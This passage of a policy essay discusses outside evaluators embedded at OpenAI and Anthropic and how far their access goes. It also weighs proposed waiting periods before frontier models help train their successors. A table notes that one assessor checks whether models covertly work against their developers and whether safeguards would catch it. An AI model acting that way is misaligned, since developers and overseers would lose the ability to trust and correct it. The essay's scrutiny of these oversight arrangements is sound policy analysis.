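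Redactions can still make an assessment hard to verify, as they did with METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted this when a British parliamentary committee asked about the evidence Anthropic had removed, but declined to supply it. The RECOVERY team, by contrast, published its death rates for any doctor to examine.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, each with a narrower task:

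| Group | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it does not have employee-like access. Its pilot lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo's six staff have four months for their assessment. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx of the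 research group Nightingale complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. The first objection is the strongest, because a bank can't end its supervisors' access.

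Transluce and METR take no payment from the companies they assess. That helps their independence but leaves them reliant on donors. NIH's committee and the Montreal Protocol's expert panels had government backing and kept working for decades.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. In September, Amodei called for slower progress. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

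The wait would stop one kind of work and let the rest continue, as the 1974 pause on some DNA experiments did. It would last about 74 days, which is now the typical gap between a company's top models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which is about enough time for METR to estimate one model's time horizon.

The estimated total delays are short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each new model brings another wait, but researchers keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI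 Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. They still suggest that the delay would be far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The wait could still be worthwhile, because testers could examine each model before it helped to build the next.

A company with close rivals also loses ground by waiting. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Vaccine makers could take risks in 2020 because governments had promised to pay, but nobody compensates an AI company for waiting. No treaty binds its foreign competitors the way the Montreal Protocol bound most makers of CFCs.

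### Too weak, or too convenient for the leaders

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and considers the 14-day wait a trivial reduction in speed. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement is largely about how long safety research needs. Waiting periods could work if a few more months per model are enough, but Lifland expects the research to take many years.

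David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since leading companies would benefit if challengers had to slow down just as they caught up.

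Some details of Amodei's plan count against the view that it is meant to protect his own company. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask Congress to override the states. A rule can also benefit both a company and the public. DuPont expected to sell substitutes when it supported limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer.
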